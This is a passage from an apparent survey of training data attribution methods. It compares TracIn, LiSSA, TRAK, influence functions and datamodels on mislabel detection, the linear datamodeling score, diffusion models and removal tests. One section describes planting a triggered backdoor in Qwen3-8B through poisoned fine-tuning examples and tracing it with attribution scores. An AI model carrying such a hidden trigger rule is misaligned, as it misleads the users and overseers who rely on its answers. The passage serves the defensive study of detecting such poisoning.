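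The first surrogate is the ordinary loss, which has the same saturation problem as in FTRACE. In the example above, a trusted cat to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 would count a twentieth as much as one to which it gives 0.8. The target logit, which is the logit of the right class, weights trusted examples equally however confident the model is, but it ignores the other classes. The hard margin also takes into account the wrong class with the highest logit.

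The table shows averages over three training runs. The precision columns give the share of mislabelled photographs in the top 1%, 5% and 10% of the ranking. The last column gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after Li and colleagues removed the top 10% and retrained the model.

| Method and surrogate | AUPRC | AUROC | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 5% | Precision, top 10% | Accuracy change |
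|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | 0.843 | 0.628 | 0.511 | +0.62 |
| Gradient similarity, logit | 0.345 | 0.598 | 0.995 | 0.527 | 0.389 | −0.45 |
| Gradient similarity, margin | 0.402 | 0.638 | 0.899 | 0.646 | 0.514 | +0.24 |
| TracIn, loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.810 | 0.690 | 0.537 | +1.06 |
| TracIn, logit | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.970 | 0.920 | 0.831 | +3.20 |
| TracIn, margin | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.902 | 0.826 | 0.704 | +2.23 |
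| LiSSA, loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | 0.964 | 0.798 | 0.651 | +1.40 |
| LiSSA, logit | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.995 | 0.708 | 0.492 | +0.11 |
| LiSSA, margin | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.781 | +2.21 |
| Representation similarity | 0.216 | 0.532 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.219 | −2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.198 | 0.497 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.197 | −1.67 |

With the loss, LiSSA has the highest AUPRC of the three methods and TracIn the lowest. With the target logit, TracIn has the highest by a wide margin. Researchers who tested only the loss, the usual default, would therefore recommend LiSSA, a second-order method, over TracIn. It is unclear why the logit helps TracIn but hurts the other two.

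The best combination also depends on the metric. TracIn with the logit has the best AUPRC, LiSSA with the loss has the best AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), and LiSSA with the margin has the best precision in the top 5%. Some of these leads, such as 0.940 against 0.920 in the top 5%, are no larger than the variation between training runs. The difference between metrics is clearer for gradient similarity with the logit, which has the lowest AUPRC of the nine combinations even though its top 1% consists almost entirely of mislabelled photographs.

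TracIn with the loss is an example. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) explains for a similar test on text. TracIn's AUROC is 0.501, about what a random ranking would get, although 69% of the photographs in its top 5% are mislabelled. The remaining mislabelled photographs must therefore rank lower, on average, than the correct ones. Their ranking doesn't matter to someone who can check only the top 2,000 photographs, but AUROC gives them as much weight as the mislabelled photographs at the top.

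### Accuracy after removing the suspects

Precision in the top 10% best predicts the gain in accuracy from removing the top 10%. Sorting the nine combinations by this precision gives the same order as sorting them by the gain, except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. AUROC is a much worse predictor, since LiSSA with the loss ranks first on AUROC but fourth on the gain. This suggests that the number of mislabelled photographs removed matters more here than which ones they are.

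The exact size of the gains is less certain. Removing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points for every method, even when 99.5% of the removed photographs were mislabelled. Li and colleagues attribute this to the instability of such a small selection, but a selection that is 99.5% mislabelled in run after run is hardly unstable. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8. Much of the change in accuracy probably comes from retraining itself, so it is safer to compare the methods with random removal than with the original model. Compared with random removal, TracIn with the logit gains nearly 5 points when the top 10% is removed.

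TracIn with the logit has the highest AUPRC at all five noise rates that Li and colleagues tried, from 5% to 40%, and on three other classifiers as well. LiSSA's lead over TracIn with the loss doesn't carry over to the other classifiers:

| Classifier | Gradient similarity, loss | TracIn, loss | LiSSA, loss | TracIn, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.401 | 0.349 | 0.535 | 0.602 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.306 | 0.501 | 0.409 | 0.746 |
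| VGG-19 | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.307 | 0.801 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.236 | 0.350 | 0.237 | 0.647 |

Memorisation may explain the change. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and the other classifiers for 100, which gave the others more time to fit the wrong labels. If they memorised those labels, the signal would be weak in the final model, which LiSSA and gradient similarity use. TracIn weights each checkpoint by the learning rate, which falls during training, so early checkpoints count most. But the classifiers and learning rates also differ, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of longer training.

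### Wrong answers and mismatched rationales

A language model's training example, unlike a class label, has several parts that can be wrong separately. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each training response contains an explanation followed by an answer. In 500 examples, they replaced only the answer. For example, one response correctly argues that a car key is about 2 inches long but then picks 2 feet. In another 500, they kept the answer but swapped in an explanation from a different question, so a question about which word doesn't belong got an explanation about water.

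They again used correct examples as the trusted set and looked for each kind of corruption separately, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.1. The surrogates were the average loss over the whole response, the average loss over the explanation alone, the answer's logit, and that logit's margin over the other choices.

For wrong answers, the answer logit and margin gave AUPRCs from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method, while the explanation loss gave only 0.11 to 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss did better. With gradient similarity, it reached 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

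The loss over the whole response includes both the explanation and the answer, but it averages over all the tokens. The answer is only a small part of them, so averaging weakens the signal from a wrong answer. Attribution methods that use this surrogate therefore find mismatched explanations more easily than wrong answers. A researcher who used it by default would conclude that the methods are bad at finding wrong answers, although they find them well with a different surrogate.

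### A planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues planted one in Qwen3-8B with 500 poisoned examples that combine the context "Review Set" with the trigger phrase "calibration protocol" and a wrong answer. Another 500 harmless examples combine the same trigger with the context "Practice Set" and the right answer, to test whether a method can do more than search for the trigger. The remaining 4,000 examples have no trigger.

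After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of new questions with both the trigger and the activating context. It still got about 94% right when either was missing. Here the query is the planted misbehaviour itself, so a good method should give the poisoned examples the highest scores. The table gives the AUPRC for two of the surrogates:

| Method | Loss over the whole response | Answer logit |
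|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |

TracIn came first with both surrogates, but its AUPRC varied much less between training runs with the answer logit (standard deviation 0.03) than with the response loss (0.22). Representation similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.492 but also ranked the harmless look-alikes highly. They made up 21% of its top 500 examples, about twice their share in a random selection, compared with 0.1% for TracIn with the logit.

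Li and colleagues then removed each method's top 500 examples, retrained the model, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered questions that get the planted answer. Removing the examples chosen by TracIn with the answer logit lowered this rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% reached by removing all 500 poisoned examples. Removing 500 random examples left it at 80.9%, so retraining alone doesn't explain the drop.

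The removal test is less sensitive than AUPRC to differences between methods. TracIn selected 84% of the poisoned examples with the answer logit and 75% with the answer margin, and removing either selection eliminated the backdoor almost entirely. Gradient similarity and TRAK selected between 10% and 22% of the poisoned examples, depending on the surrogate, and removing their selections had almost no effect. The model apparently does not learn the rule if too few poisoned examples remain, so the outcome depends mainly on whether a method removes enough of them.

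The query matters as much as the surrogate. None of the four methods reached an AUPRC above 0.309 with any surrogate when the query had the right answer instead of the planted one, or when its question lacked the trigger. The high scores therefore depend on knowing both the trigger and what it makes the model do, and an investigator who only suspects a backdoor would know neither.

TracIn also does well on Gemma-2-9B, with an AUPRC of 0.855 for the answer logit, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scores only 0.464, just above gradient similarity (0.448) and well below representation similarity (0.626). Llama had learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%. Three models are too few to be sure, but this would fit the memorisation account, since a model that hasn't fully learned the poisoned examples should still have large gradients on them at the end of training.

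### Whether simple gradient methods are better at cleaning

Some evidence supports the common claim that simple gradient methods beat second-order ones at finding bad data. Cosine methods did better than EK-FAC in most of DATE-LM's toxicity tests. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a new influence method and reports a self-influence test on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. The new method found about as many wrong labels as TracIn, but on average 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK.

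Older comparisons support the claim less than one might expect. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) found that influence functions rank training texts much as the plain gradient dot product does, which suggests that the Hessian adds little. The paper didn't test label cleaning, but it did test whether the methods find examples that teach a classifier the bad shortcut that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. The average word overlap in the top ten examples was 0.44 for both influence functions and the dot product, hardly above the 0.40 for random examples. It was 0.56 for the gradient cosine, with or without the Hessian. Scaling the gradients to length one therefore mattered much more than using second-order information.

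Rankings with and without the Hessian may also agree closely partly because the inverse Hessian was approximated weakly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used LiSSA with a large scaling factor to help it converge. A larger factor makes each correction smaller, so with too few corrections the result stays close to the original gradient.

K and Søgaard tested backdoors in models that classify handwritten characters. They put a trigger on 100 training images, changed the labels of those images, and averaged each method's scores over 20 models. On MNIST digits, every method scored the poisoned images as more influential than the clean ones. On handwritten letters, only gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn did. Influence functions failed on the letters even though K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly. The plain dot product, the simplest gradient method, also failed.

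Simplicity is therefore a poor explanation for why some methods do well in these tests. Most of those methods use checkpoints saved during training or scale the gradients to length one, and a second-order method can also scale its gradients this way. LiSSA also beats both simpler methods on ResNet-18 when the surrogate is the loss.

### Why detection doesn't require predicting a retrained model

Bae and colleagues write that the connection between tasks like mislabel detection and counterfactual prediction is "often unclear", and that progress on one may not improve the other. One reason is that detection needs much less information than counterfactual prediction. A score of 1 for every mislabelled photograph and 0 for every other would get a perfect AUPRC. But those scores are the same for every query, so they can't show which photographs affect the model's answer for a cat and which affect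 its answer for a ship. Predicting a retrained model's output requires that information.

Li and colleagues show that a detector may need neither a Hessian nor earlier checkpoints. Representation similarity ignores labels and is no better than chance at finding wrong answers in the science questions (AUPRC 0.100). They multiplied it by two factors, one for the model's error on the training example and one for how the measured behaviour depends on the model's output, which gives the same form as the formula for the mislabelled cat. The AUPRC rose to between 0.97 and 0.98 for the middle layers they tried, higher than for any of the gradient methods.

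Self-influence is even less informative about the model's other predictions, because the only query is the example itself. It works best for isolated mistakes. Myrtakis and colleagues compared it with three ways of combining TracIn scores over a clean validation set. Self-influence was the best at finding randomly changed labels, but none of the four could find anomalies, such as pictures of clothes in a dataset of digits. If the added pictures all have the same label, learning some can help the model fit the others, so it doesn't have to change much to fit each one. Li and colleagues saw something similar with the backdoor, where all 500 poisoned examples teach the same rule and so none of them stands out. The length of the gradient, which gives the same ranking as self-influence without a Hessian, had an AUPRC of only 0.115, barely above chance.

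A perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect can also miss bad examples when several of them teach the model the same thing. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a test with 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, of which influence functions ranked only two in the top 190. Retraining without individual images showed that many of the poisoned ones had an effect nearly as low as that of correct images, because the other 19 remained in the training set. A more accurate estimate would therefore have missed them too.

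## Predicting the output of retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well summed attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data, often half of it. This tests larger changes to the data than removing a single example. Datamodels and second-order methods tend to score highest, even though second-order methods have often done badly at finding texts that state a fact.

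### Why datamodels and second-order methods lead

Datamodels have the most direct advantage, because the LDS tests them on the same kind of random subsets that researchers fit them to. Least squares finds the set of per-example scores whose sums have the highest Pearson correlation with the outputs. With enough retrained models and no penalty term, other methods can therefore match a datamodel on that correlation but not beat it. The LDS uses rank correlation, which usually gives similar values. A datamodel's LDS is therefore best read as an estimate of the highest LDS that any fixed per-example scores could reach.

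In 2023, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on an image classifier and on BERT, a text model, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Existing influence-function estimates, representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity did much worse. Later work suggests that poor approximations of the inverse Hessian accounted for a large part of the influence functions' poor results, which had made them look unsuitable for neural networks.

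A small linear regression shows why the Hessian should help. Suppose 100 training examples have the input $(1,0)$, one has the input $(0,1)$, and the model makes the same small error on all of them. The query's input is $(1,1)$. Gradient similarity gives all 101 examples the same score. But removing any one of the 100 would change the model little, because the other 99 provide the same information, while no other example can replace the single one. The Hessian reflects this difference, since its curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives each of the 100 a hundredth of the single example's score.

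Directions with low curvature therefore get the most weight, and they are also the hardest to approximate. Let $v$ be the query's gradient, $G$ a standard stand-in for the Hessian and $\lambda$ the small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. LiSSA, the iterative method, approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ by repeating the step

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\big[(G+\lambda I)u_k-v\big]$$

The step size $\eta$ has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature. If another direction has a thousandth of that curvature, each step closes only about a thousandth of the remaining gap there. LiSSA can therefore need thousands of steps, and stopping early gives the low-curvature directions too little weight. EK-FAC is much faster, but its simplifying assumptions introduce errors that more computation can't remove.

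Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two in a method called ASTRA. They multiply each LiSSA correction by the approximate inverse from EK-FAC, which evens out the differences in curvature:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\,(P+\lambda' I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)u_k-v\big]$$

Here $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation of $G$. If the process starts from zero with $\eta=1$ and $\lambda'=\lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve it. A few hundred steps were enough in their experiments.

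With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging scores across several trained models. On a convolutional network, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. The two methods use the same formula and differ mainly in how accurately they invert the matrix, so this is good evidence that curvature matters for the LDS. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also tested leaving out the low-curvature directions and found that good estimates depend on including them.

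Another way to improve the predictions is to drop the assumption that training has reached an optimum. SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and needs only six checkpoints. It outperformed earlier methods at predicting the outputs of retrained models and at finding examples whose removal flips a prediction. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages.

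### When the effects of examples don't add up

Because the LDS sums the scores of individual training examples, a method can only do well if the examples' effects are roughly additive. Park and colleagues chose sums because most attribution methods already assume additivity. Datamodels do so explicitly, and influence functions do so through a first-order approximation.

Four training examples are enough to show how badly a sum can fail. Examples 1 and 2 form a pair, examples 3 and 4 form another, and the output is the number of complete pairs in the training set:

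$$f(S)=[1\in S\ \text{and}\ 2\in S]+[3\in S\ \text{and}\ 4\in S]$$

With all four examples, the output is 2. The Shapley value is a well-known way to divide this output among the examples. It is the average change in output when an example joins the training set, with the four examples arriving in random order. Example 1 adds 1 if example 2 is already there, which happens half the time, and otherwise adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The other three examples also have a value of 0.5, which is correct because all four should be treated alike, and the values add up to 2.

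These values give every two-element subset the same predicted output, $0.5+0.5=1$, while the actual output is 1 for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ and 0 for the other four subsets. The LDS is undefined here because a correlation divides by the spread of the predictions, which is zero. Leave-one-out effects have the same problem. They are all equal, because removing any example breaks one pair and lowers the output by 1.

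No other scores would do better. The two examples left out of each subset form another subset with the same output. The two subsets' summed scores always add up to the total of all four scores, so if one subset is above the middle of the predicted ranking, the other is equally far below it. Their contributions to the correlation cancel, so the LDS is exactly 0 unless the scores give every subset the same sum. Changing the subset size doesn't help, because the output is 0 for every subset of one example and 1 for every subset of three.

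The output is nevertheless easy to describe. If $z_i$ is 1 when example $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, it is $z_1z_2+z_3z_4$. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, propose datamodels that can represent such products. One version predicts the output of a model trained on a selection of $d$ groups of examples as

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j\big)$$

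Each product can involve any number of groups, but the number of products, $R$, stays small. Suppose a model answers each of $m$ questions correctly only if a particular set of groups is present. Heidari and colleagues prove that $m$ products can then represent the model's accuracy exactly, and that fewer are not enough if the sets don't overlap. The paired example needs two products.

They tested this on a task designed to have strong interactions. A small transformer must chain three operations to answer each question, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3, and the training data for the operations is divided into 24 groups. After training on 1,024 selections of groups, about 0.006% of all possible selections, their best version had a squared prediction error 89% lower than that of a linear datamodel. The gain was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the share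 of variance explained on unseen selections rose from 0.579 to 0.668. Additivity was therefore a tolerable approximation in this more ordinary setting.

More accurate scores don't remove this limit. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, estimates the effect of changing an example's weight by differentiating through the training process. Heidari and colleagues point out that its predictions for a subset are still additive if they are sums of fixed per-example scores.

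### The fraction of data in each subset

The paired example is extreme because the training set is so small. In a large training set, a sum can partly predict an output that depends on a pair of examples. Suppose the output depends on only two examples out of thousands, and each subset keeps a random fraction $\alpha$ of the data. If the output needs both examples, the best sum explains $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the variance between subsets. If either example is enough, the best sum explains $2(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$.

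| Fraction of the data kept | Both examples necessary | Either example enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The fraction of the data in each subset therefore affects which outputs a sum can predict. At 90%, most subsets contain both examples. If the output requires both, losing either one has the same effect, roughly as a sum would predict. If either one is enough, the output changes only in the rare subsets that lack both, and a sum can't isolate those subsets.

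Keeping half the data treats the two cases equally, but it also makes each training set very different from the full one, while influence functions describe the effects of small changes. If either of two examples is enough to produce an output, the leave-one-out effect of each is zero, but about a quarter of the half-sized subsets contain neither. A method that estimates leave-one-out effects perfectly can therefore still fail to predict the outputs of the retrained models.

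### One bad score and the choice of settings

A sum depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For example, a method might score 10,000 training examples, whose true effects vary around zero, and get every score exactly right except one, which is 100 times the typical size. Since $100^2=10{,}000$, this one error adds as much variance to the sums as all the other scores together, and the Pearson correlation over random halves falls from 1 to about 0.71. In a ranking, the same error would only move the other examples down by one place, and it would hardly change the result of a test that removes the top 100.

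Scores can also change a lot with a method's settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of common methods on a small network for MNIST digits, a ResNet-9 classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. It calculated each LDS from 50 retrained models. For one version of influence functions, raising the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. A change this large could easily reverse the order of two methods if only one of them is tuned.

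The best settings also differ between models. A checkpoint from the fifth pass through the data worked best for MNIST but poorly for the cats and dogs data. Later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS, and Wang, Deng and colleagues can't yet explain why.

Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall when they compressed the gradients less, although less compression should preserve more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues explained this result by finding that larger compressed gradients need more regularisation. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, keeping more of the gradient does improve the LDS.

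Tuning $\lambda$ on the LDS takes hundreds of retrained models. Someone applying these methods to a large model won't have those, so a published LDS that depends on such tuning is higher than they can expect to get. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining, and it worked well for several versions of influence functions.

### Noise from retraining

Averaging each subset's output over several random seeds still leaves some noise in the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers the score. Let $\nu$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With $R$ seeds per subset, a Pearson correlation that would be $\rho$ without noise becomes

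$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}$$

They measured $\nu$ in three common settings and found typical values of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. The table uses these to calculate the expected LDS of a method with perfect predictions. The calculation uses the conversion to rank correlation that Vary and colleagues recommend, which assumes normally distributed values.

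| Setting | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With five seeds, an LDS of 0.5 is therefore two thirds of the attainable maximum on CIFAR-10 but only about half on QNLI. On a given query, the noise shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it should rarely change which method scores highest. It mainly makes scores hard to compare across datasets, or across papers that use different numbers of seeds.

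Training more models per subset reduces the shrinkage but leaves fewer subsets for the same amount of computation. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the variance between seeds, which requires only two seeds per subset, and subtract its share from the variance of the averaged outputs before calculating the correlation. In theory, a thousandfold increase in retraining cuts the error by a factor of about 10 with ordinary averaging and about 32 with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds. The same approach can reproduce an ordinary five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings, which is useful for comparing results with older papers.

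The number of subsets introduces a smaller bias. With $m$ subsets, the expected value of the measured rank correlation is

$$\mathbb E[\hat\rho]=\frac{(m-2)\rho+3\tau}{m+1}$$

where $\rho$ now stands for the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero, so the measured LDS is too. If the true LDS is 0.48 and the values are normally distributed, $\tau$ is 0.33. The LDS is then about 0.04 too low with 10 subsets but only 0.004 too low with 100. Averaging over many queries doesn't remove this bias.

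Solving the equation for $\rho$ gives an unbiased estimate:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unb}}=\frac{(m+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{m-2}$$

In a test with TRAK on CIFAR-10, using 32 subsets with a version of this correction was as accurate as using 96 without it. Even four subsets gave a result within about 3% of the one from 300.

Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model the method uses. Averaging the scores from $E$ models reduces this noise, and the correlation follows the same kind of formula, with the noise-to-signal ratio $c$ of the scores in place of $\nu$. But $c$ differs between methods, so the noise can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A would reach a correlation of 0.6 without noise and has $c=3$, while method B would reach 0.5 and has $c=0.2$. With one model each, A reaches 0.30 and B reaches 0.46. With 20 models each, A reaches 0.56 and B reaches 0.50.

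These numbers are invented, but Vary and colleagues found that single-model TRAK scores are especially noisy. Their formula can predict the LDS of a large group of models from a small group. Two models were usually enough to come within 0.008 of the measured value, though single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five.

### Scores from untrained models and stand-ins

An attribution method can predict the outputs of retrained models better than chance even when it uses only untrained models. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attribution scores from models with random parameters, using a logistic regression and a three-layer network for MNIST and ResNet-9 for images of cats and dogs. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero, and it rose as they averaged over more untrained models. Influence functions and TracIn also did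 better than chance, but not as well as TRAK.

They saw something similar with GPT-2 on WikiText-2. TRAK scores computed from the pretrained model, before it had trained on any WikiText-2 examples, had an LDS of 0.182, while scores from the fine-tuned model had an LDS of 0.161. With only 50 subsets, this difference is too small to show that fine-tuning made the scores worse, but fine-tuning evidently didn't help much.

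One likely reason is that a network's structure makes it treat some inputs as similar even before training. For example, two photographs with the same shapes and colours can produce similar gradients in an untrained convolutional network. If trained copies of that network also generalise from one photograph to the other, the untrained gradients contain useful information about the trained copies.

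Zhang and colleagues also trained substitute models and used their TRAK scores to predict the outputs of a different target model. The table shows the results when the target was ResNet-9.

| Model used to compute the scores | Size relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
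| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Network without convolutions | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |

TinyResNet has 1.5% of the target's parameters but keeps about two thirds of the LDS, while the much larger ResNet-18 keeps less than a third. Similar structure seems to matter more than similar size. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

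The LDS is still a valid measure of how well scores predict the average output of models that share a structure and a training procedure, and a related model can help with that prediction. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the LDS can't show whether the scores explain one particular trained model. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful answer but would not have done so if it had been trained with a different random seed. Someone investigating that answer wants information specific to that training run, which a method with a high LDS might not provide at all.

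### Diffusion models

Results for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, raise a similar problem. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) introduced D-TRAK, a version of TRAK with a much higher LDS. Its design choices have less theoretical justification than TRAK's.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, go further and leave out the model, so their method, NDA, gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. NDA cuts the generated image and all the training images into small patches, adds noise to the generated image at several levels, and gives a training image a high score if its patches closely match those of the generated image. They base the patch weights on a formula for how an ideal diffusion model that works on local patches would remove noise.

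To calculate the LDS, Zhao and colleagues trained three models on each of 64 random halves of the training data. The table gives the results for generated images. CLIP is a separate model that turns images into vectors.

| Method | Cats and dogs, or similar two-class set (CIFAR-2) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw pixels | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Cosine of CLIP vectors | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
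| NDA | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| TracIn | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| D-TRAK | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

D-TRAK leads on all three datasets, but NDA, which doesn't use the model, comes second, far ahead of TRAK. Comparing pixels also beats the gradient dot product on all three datasets and TRAK on CIFAR-10. Scaling the gradients to length one has almost no effect here, although it made the largest difference for TrackStar on C4.

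Zhao and colleagues chose NDA's patch sizes and other settings by their LDS on validation images. This probably raised NDA's score, though the table uses only images not used for tuning. The scores in the table are low, so much of the variation in the retrained models' outputs remains unexplained. Some of it must be noise, since three seeds per subset may be too few to average it out.

The ranking of the top methods can change when the test is to remove training images and retrain the model. For each of 60 generated images, Zhao and colleagues deleted the 1,000 highest-scored training images, trained a new model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. On CIFAR-2, which has 5,000 training images, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.43 using NDA's scores and 7.68 using D-TRAK's. On CelebA, the distances were 14.38 and 13.18. A larger distance is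 better on this test, so NDA did better than D-TRAK on both datasets, although D-TRAK has the higher LDS.

When the researchers compared the images with CLIP instead, D-TRAK stayed slightly ahead. The similarity between the old and new images fell to 0.91 for D-TRAK and 0.92 for NDA on CIFAR-2, and to 0.93 and 0.94 on CelebA. NDA matches pixels, so a pixel-distance test may suit it better. The disagreement thus comes partly from the behaviour the researchers chose to measure, even with the same images and retrained models.

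### Removing the highest-scored examples

Top-$k$ removal tests on classifiers also give good results to methods that don't try to predict the loss. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the answer to a query becomes without them. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction, and base it on the trained network's gradients. The score of a group $S$, which they call InfoLoss, is

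$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(q)\mid D\setminus S\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(q)\mid D\big)}$$

These variances depend on the training inputs but not directly on their labels. InfoLoss therefore doesn't estimate whether an example pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it. A faster variant, InfoGain, measures how much the uncertainty would fall if the model trained on the group alone. Both methods add examples to the group one at a time and account for those already in it, so they don't count near-duplicates twice.

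Tailor and colleagues tested these methods on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The queries were 100 test images from each image dataset and 50 RTE examples, all of which the model had classified correctly. They counted how many of these predictions flipped after they removed training examples and retrained the model.

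On Fashion-MNIST, InfoLoss and both versions of InfoGain flipped more predictions than every other method, however many examples were removed. EK-FAC influence functions came closest. On CIFAR-10, the new methods led again, but TRAK was almost as good. On RTE, EK-FAC usually led when few examples were removed, and InfoLoss and InfoGain caught up when more were removed.

The test may favour the new methods because every method could choose only from training examples of the query's own class, which mostly support the right answer. Ignoring the sign of a score matters little among these examples, but over the whole training set an unsigned score might select examples that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may have increased the effect. They also tuned the noise level of their own methods on separate data.

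The lead may also come from choosing examples as a group. Influence functions and TRAK score each example separately and then take the top $k$, which ignores how the examples overlap. Testing whether TRAK also improves when it chooses examples one at a time with the same kind of correction would help show whether the measure of uncertainty or the way of building the group matters more.

TRAK's good result on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to a backdoor test with the same kind of network. Tailor and colleagues added small black-and-white patterns to 1% of the training images and changed their labels, with 50 altered images for each class. They then used triggered test images as queries:

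| Method | MRR | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.217 | 0.010 |
| TRAK | 0.189 | 0.009 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.504 | 0.058 |
| Representation similarity | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| InfoGain | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| InfoLoss | 0.999 | 1.000 |

TRAK's top 50 contained no more of the altered images than a random selection would, while representation similarity found nearly all of them. Unlike the queries in the removal test, these queries contain a pattern that the model links to a wrong label. A method that identifies the ordinary images supporting an ordinary prediction can evidently miss the images from which the model learned a special rule.

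InfoLoss did well on both tests but poorly when Tailor and colleagues used the scores to choose images to keep. They selected 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained a new model on only those 500 images. Accuracy was 35.3% with InfoGain, 30.8% with random choice, 23.2% with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK. InfoLoss also did much worse than InfoGain. Much of the shortfall for EK-FAC and TRAK came from choosing too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved their results substantially and often put the stronger ones ahead of InfoLoss, but they remained below InfoGain.

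## Removing an example, reweighting it or training on it once more

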